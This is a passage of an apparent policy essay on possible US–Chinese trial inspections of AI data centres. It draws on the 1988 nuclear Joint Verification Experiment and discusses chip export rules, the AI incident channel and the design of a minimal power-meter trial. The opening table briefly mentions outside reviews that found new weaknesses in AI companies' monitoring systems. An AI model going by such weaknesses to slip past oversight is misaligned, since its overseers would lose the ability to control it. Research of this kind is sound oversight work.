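| UK AISI, with OpenMined | Anthropic | A public model standing in for a secret one | Procedure worked |
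| AVERI and Singapore's institute | Google | A commercial model on a protected processor | Tests ran, no scores published |
| Amodo | Amodo | Its own hardware | Memory-wipe times only |
| Lucid | European research institute | Two servers, which the host will try to use to cheat | None reported |
| US and UK institutes | AI companies | Unreleased models | Some findings published |
| METR and Redwood | OpenAI | Transcripts and monitoring systems | Incident report and new weaknesses |
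| METR | Anthropic | Monitoring systems, then employee-like access | New weaknesses, embedded work under way |

Some of these trials crossed borders, since the British and Singaporean institutes tested models from American companies. But both governments are on friendly terms with the United States, and none of the trials included an American visit to a British or Singaporean facility in return. None tested whether a government or company had declared all its chips.

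Unlike most hosts of chemical trials, AI companies have let in real outsiders. But their trials lack the common reporting format used in the chemical trials, and there is no treaty conference to receive their results. According to NDTV, METR proposed some common terms for AI companies in October 2026, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

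## Would rival governments inspect each other's AI facilities?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but press reports of their talks mention no proposal from either side to inspect the other's data centres. Someone may have raised the idea in private. The United States seems unlikely to propose inspections for now, because President Donald Trump opposes the kind of international rules whose compliance inspectors would check.

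### From the incident channel to Shenzhen

Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that shortly before the Washington meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an American proposal for a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said he wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". On 26 September both governments said they would set up such a channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They signed no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

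The channel had been announced but was still not operating in mid-November, and senior officials mostly had to contact each other directly, VOA (2026) reported. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

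Bessent expected the Shenzhen talks to cover more than accidents. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides would exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the dialogue has come to verification, but officials can share testing practices without giving the other side access to a model.

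Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He also said AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it".

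These words rule out a treaty more clearly than they rule out a trial. A trial held by consent does not regulate anyone, and Reagan agreed to the JVE while opposing further limits on nuclear testing. But Reagan could use the results because he had made better verification his condition for ratifying an existing limit, whereas Trump has no AI limit to ratify.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still sees the dialogue as a possible way to build confidence. Progress on older subjects has been slow too. The two militaries already have rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, which they review every year. Yet in November they were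 still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, which differing views within the US administration had slowed, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### The new chip controls

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at a loophole in its chip controls. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that chips rented abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

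Under the US rule described in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips provide. Chip exporters and data centres must check who owns their customers. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the Commerce Department considers chips sent there more likely to reach a forbidden destination. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, adds that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must identify their end users.

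The rule gives Washington some of the information an inspector would want, and it doesn't require China's agreement. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give Washington more. Because the United States can get this information by controlling the supply of chips, it has less reason to offer China a reciprocal visit. But the rule covers only places that depend on American chips, so Washington can't use it to see what happens in a data centre in China that runs on Chinese ones.

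### Who wants a trial?

People in the AI industry have asked for more than an incident channel. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

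The letter's signers want the ability to slow down but do not ask anyone to do so yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, although the signers made up only about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The letter mentions neither inspections nor China. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed it, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. His colleague Jason Wolfe wanted stronger transparency at home first, then "credible, verifiable international coordination".

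Mowshowitz thinks the letter's vagueness was deliberate and helped it attract signatures. Because the letter is vague, nobody who signed it has agreed to let Chinese inspectors into a data centre. It is good evidence that the industry wants the tools to exist, but little evidence of whether companies would accept their use.

Amodo Design's appeal for verification research builds on the letter and also covers Lucid Computing's work. Amodo Design argues that verification tools could let the United States and China pace AI development "without having to naively trust one another". The two sides would agree on a few claims to check, and the facility's owner would withhold its model weights and its customers' data. Amodo Design names the JVE and Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear tests, as models for this work. Both Amodo Design and Lucid Computing build verification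 equipment, so they would gain from a trial.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, also cites the JVE. She imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. She argues that the project should still prepare for an agreement with China to delay AGI, in case racing ahead proves too dangerous. She wants a national laboratory to develop verification methods and work on them with other countries. Historically, she writes, "adversaries have collaborated on the development of verification mechanisms even as they competed".

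In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concludes from the record of nuclear agreements that governments could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification has been, but only after substantial preparation. They would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an "initial, incomplete verification system" whose gaps they could close quickly once they had the political will. A trial inspection could be an early part of such a system, because it would set a precedent for access before governments had agreed on any limits.

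### What the JVE was for

The main American aim in the JVE was to win Soviet acceptance of CORRTEX. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the JVE "developed and tested seismic monitoring techniques", and the two governments did record both explosions with seismometers, but the United States declined to use the seismic stations already running near Semipalatinsk.

Both methods tested in the JVE already worked before the experiment. American scientists had used CORRTEX in many of their own tests, and seismologists had decades of records. The United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over which method to adopt. The methods for checking AI compute are much less mature, so a US-Chinese trial held now would be closer to joint research. Each government would be less committed to a particular method, but would also have less to show a sceptical legislature afterwards.

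TASS complained in 1988 that Washington had chosen CORRTEX, a method that suited American policy. China would have stronger grounds for such a complaint if the United States proposed equipment designed by an American chip company. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a defence contract with Nvidia to develop controls built into AI chips, including devices that block forbidden work. That may be the quickest way to get a working device, but the Chinese government would have to trust an American product to enforce limits on its data centres and never switch them off for another reason.

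### Nobody has agreed on a limit

In 1988 inspectors were checking a limit of 150 kt, which the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted fourteen years earlier. The United States and China have not agreed on any limit for AI. Their understanding about military decisions comes closest to a rule, but they have not said what counts as a major operation or how large a part a human must play. A visit to a data centre could not settle either question. A power meter can help show that chips are training a model, but it cannot show whether an officer approved an attack.

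The two sides could still practise on a provisional rule, such as "these chips will not train a model this week". The states that held chemical trial inspections worked from a draft treaty that changed as they learned. But they had already agreed that they wanted a ban, and they had a conference to report to. A US-Chinese trial without a shared aim could end like the Black Sea measurements of 1989, which showed that a detector worked but brought the US and Soviet governments no closer to agreement.

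Bessent said the two governments would compare how they test models before release, so they may already be able to pursue a narrower aim. They could try to agree on how to carry out one test and report its result, without accepting any limit on what their companies build.

### Companies own the sites

The 1988 explosions took place on land that each government controlled. Private companies own most leading American AI facilities, so the government would need the owners' consent or a law to let foreign inspectors in. The United States faced the same problem under the Wyoming memorandum and the CWC. Customers also have a stake in what inspectors can see. Even Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which gives outsiders unusually wide access, excludes customer data.

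It can also be unclear which country an AI facility belongs to. A Chinese company may train a model in Malaysia on American chips owned by a Singaporean firm. In 1988, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded their bombs at their own test sites. If the estimate Singh reports is right, visits confined to Chinese territory would miss about a quarter of China's AI compute.

Each government could begin by inspecting its own companies. Triolo proposes the same order for incidents, with domestic reporting first and warnings to other countries later. The US government already tests some unreleased models by agreement with their developers. The two governments could then exchange reports in a common format, as states did after their chemical weapons trial inspections. This would train inspectors and show what companies will tolerate, but it would not reassure a rival government,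 which would have only the host's report to rely on.

Neither government is likely to rely on such reports for long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would create a joint technical body to check compliance. The United States and China would each still run their own verification effort, based on their intelligence services, and would receive everything the joint body learned.

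Trials could start sooner if a company volunteered a site, as Akzo did with its chemical plant. A government laboratory with its own computers would be simpler still, since no company would have to agree and the machines need not hold customers' data. But such a site may have little in common with the commercial data centres that an agreement would have to cover.

### A copied model works anywhere

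The visitors to Nevada and Semipalatinsk could learn a bomb's yield, but that single figure isn't enough to build the bomb. They could also have learned secrets from, for instance, the bomb's electromagnetic pulse, though even a perfect recording of it would have given them only clues to the design. An inspector who copied an AI model's weights would have the model itself. GLM-5.1, the model that Pour Demain audited, has about 744 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about 1.5 terabytes and fit on a portable drive.

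The simplest protection against theft is to keep valuable model weights out of the building. The two sides could hold the trial in a data centre that the owner has not yet filled, or in an older one due for replacement, and run only published models there. The inspectors could still practise counting chips, fitting meters and identifying workloads.

A trial inspection in an empty building would protect the owner well, but it would leave out most of what makes inspection difficult. It would not show whether a company could keep serving its customers while inspectors worked beside the machines, or whether it could keep them from seeing too much. An empty building is better for testing instruments than for testing how much intrusion a host will tolerate. The two sides would eventually need a second trial at a working site, with the access rules used at chemical and military sites.

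The risk from visitors also has to be compared with the risk without them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies might be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights without their government's help. If a rival can already break in over the network, escorted visitors who may not touch the computers add less risk than they seem to. They might still add some, because seeing a building's layout and security helps a rival plan an attack.

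### Seventeen months is a long time in AI

The Soviet Union suggested joint experiments in April 1987, and the second JVE explosion took place 17 months later, in September 1988. The physics of explosions did not change in that time, but AI models change quickly. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, explaining why he signed the July letter, said he expected new models every couple of weeks that would significantly worsen the consequences of misuse. A model's owner might stop using it before diplomats had agreed on how to test it.

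Notice periods would cause the same difficulty. The 1990 protocol requires a host to announce a large nuclear test at least 200 days ahead. A developer could plan and finish a 90-day training run in that time.

Inspectors who arrived late would also find less evidence. Seismologists could return to old recordings of Soviet tests and correct their estimates years later. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that inspectors at a data centre would find "no physical traces distinguishing between permitted and prohibited computations". Kimpson's experiments suggest that the chips' power use does leave a trace while they are running. Once the run is over, inspectors depend on whatever records somebody kept.

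An AI facility's buildings, chips and power supplies change more slowly than its models. A trial that measured these would stay useful longer than one that tested a particular model. Inspectors could also leave sealed meters in place between visits, so that the record would not depend on when they arrived. They would have to recalibrate the meters when a new type of chip was installed, because its power pattern might be different.

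The negotiations need not take 17 months either. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to the JVE in December 1987, and the first explosion followed eight months later. Much of the work in between was drilling shafts and shipping heavy equipment. A trial with two servers and a box of meters would need far less preparation. The politics would probably take longest, since the AI incident channel, which requires no visits, was still not operating almost two months after the governments announced it.

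### Access to the chips is itself valuable

The United States limits which chips China can have, so a visit that brought Chinese engineers close to the best American equipment would give them access that Washington is trying to deny them. China also has reason to worry about visits to its own sites. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Singh reports the claim but cites no confirmation. If it is true, an American inspector who counted the chips at one of those companies' sites would be collecting evidence of smuggling.

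Counting chips is technically the easiest check, but it may be one of the hardest for China to accept because it could easily expose smuggled chips. Chemical plant owners rarely had to fear that inspectors would find a smuggled reactor.

Technology controls have stopped a verification project before, when the US government decided it could not send the equipment for its planned seismic station near Moscow.

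Using Nvidia's H200 chip could avoid much of the problem. It is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, so both sides could legally work on the same hardware. They would also have some published results to compare against, since Amodo Design's prototype, Kimpson's sensor experiment and Pour Demain's audit all used H200s. The servers would be somewhat more neutral if engineers from a third country bought and checked them before handing them over, though China would still have to trust an American design.

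Using only the H200 has a drawback, because China is buying few of them while it builds up its own chip industry. A monitor calibrated on an H200 may give wrong readings on a Chinese chip, much as a formula fitted to explosions in Nevada gave wrong estimates for those in Kazakhstan. The Americans would therefore learn most from measuring Chinese chips, but China has good reason to refuse, since power readings could reveal how efficient those chips are.

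### The smallest trial

In the least demanding option, each government's testers would stay in their own country and run an agreed set of tests on the same two published models, one Chinese and one American. They would exchange sealed results on the same day and then try to explain any differences. The American, British and Singaporean institutes did something similar with a published Meta model in 2024. A Chinese-American trial would fit the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described, so neither leader would need to change policy.

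Each side would risk little except revealing how it tests, and it could limit that by leaving out its most sensitive tests. The two governments would learn whether their specialists can agree on a procedure and get the same answer from it, but nothing about each other's facilities.

The smallest trial with an actual visit might look like this:

1. Each government sets up two servers with eight H200 chips each in one of its own buildings, away from any working data centre and with no outside network connection.
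2. The visitors bring two identical sets of power meters. The host picks one set to take apart and the visitors install the other.
3. A referee from a third country runs published models in an order that neither side knows.
4. Both teams report when they think the chips were training, and the referee then reveals the answers.
5. The two governments agree in advance that neither will use anything from the visit to enforce chip controls.

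Sixteen chips have about 2% of the computing power at which the new American rule requires a licence for data centres serving Chinese companies, though the sales to China would still need separate licences. Hosts tend to suspect visitors' equipment, as both Washington and Moscow did in the earlier inspections, so the host would choose one of two sets of meters to dismantle. If the visitors don't know which set the host will choose, they can't safely hide anything in either.

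The greatest risk for Washington would be political. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive, amid spying allegations that Beijing calls groundless. Members of Congress who want tighter chip controls would probably attack any visit by Chinese engineers, however few chips they saw. The visitors would also learn how well American methods detect training and which ways of disguising it work.

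Beijing would have to worry that admitting Americans to a room with 16 chips would lead to requests to see a real data centre. Refusing would look suspicious, even if the reason was commercial secrecy or embarrassment about where the chips came from. Beijing might also doubt the promise about enforcement, since an American official who had seen something useful could not forget it.

Both governments would risk overstating a success. A leader who wanted good news from a summit could present a week of correct readings as proof that the two countries can monitor each other's AI, though the teams would have tested only 16 chips that each host had bought for the trial. A failure could also do harm. If the visit ended in a quarrel over a confiscated meter, it might involve the same officials who were supposed to respond to each other's calls when an AI system caused an accident.
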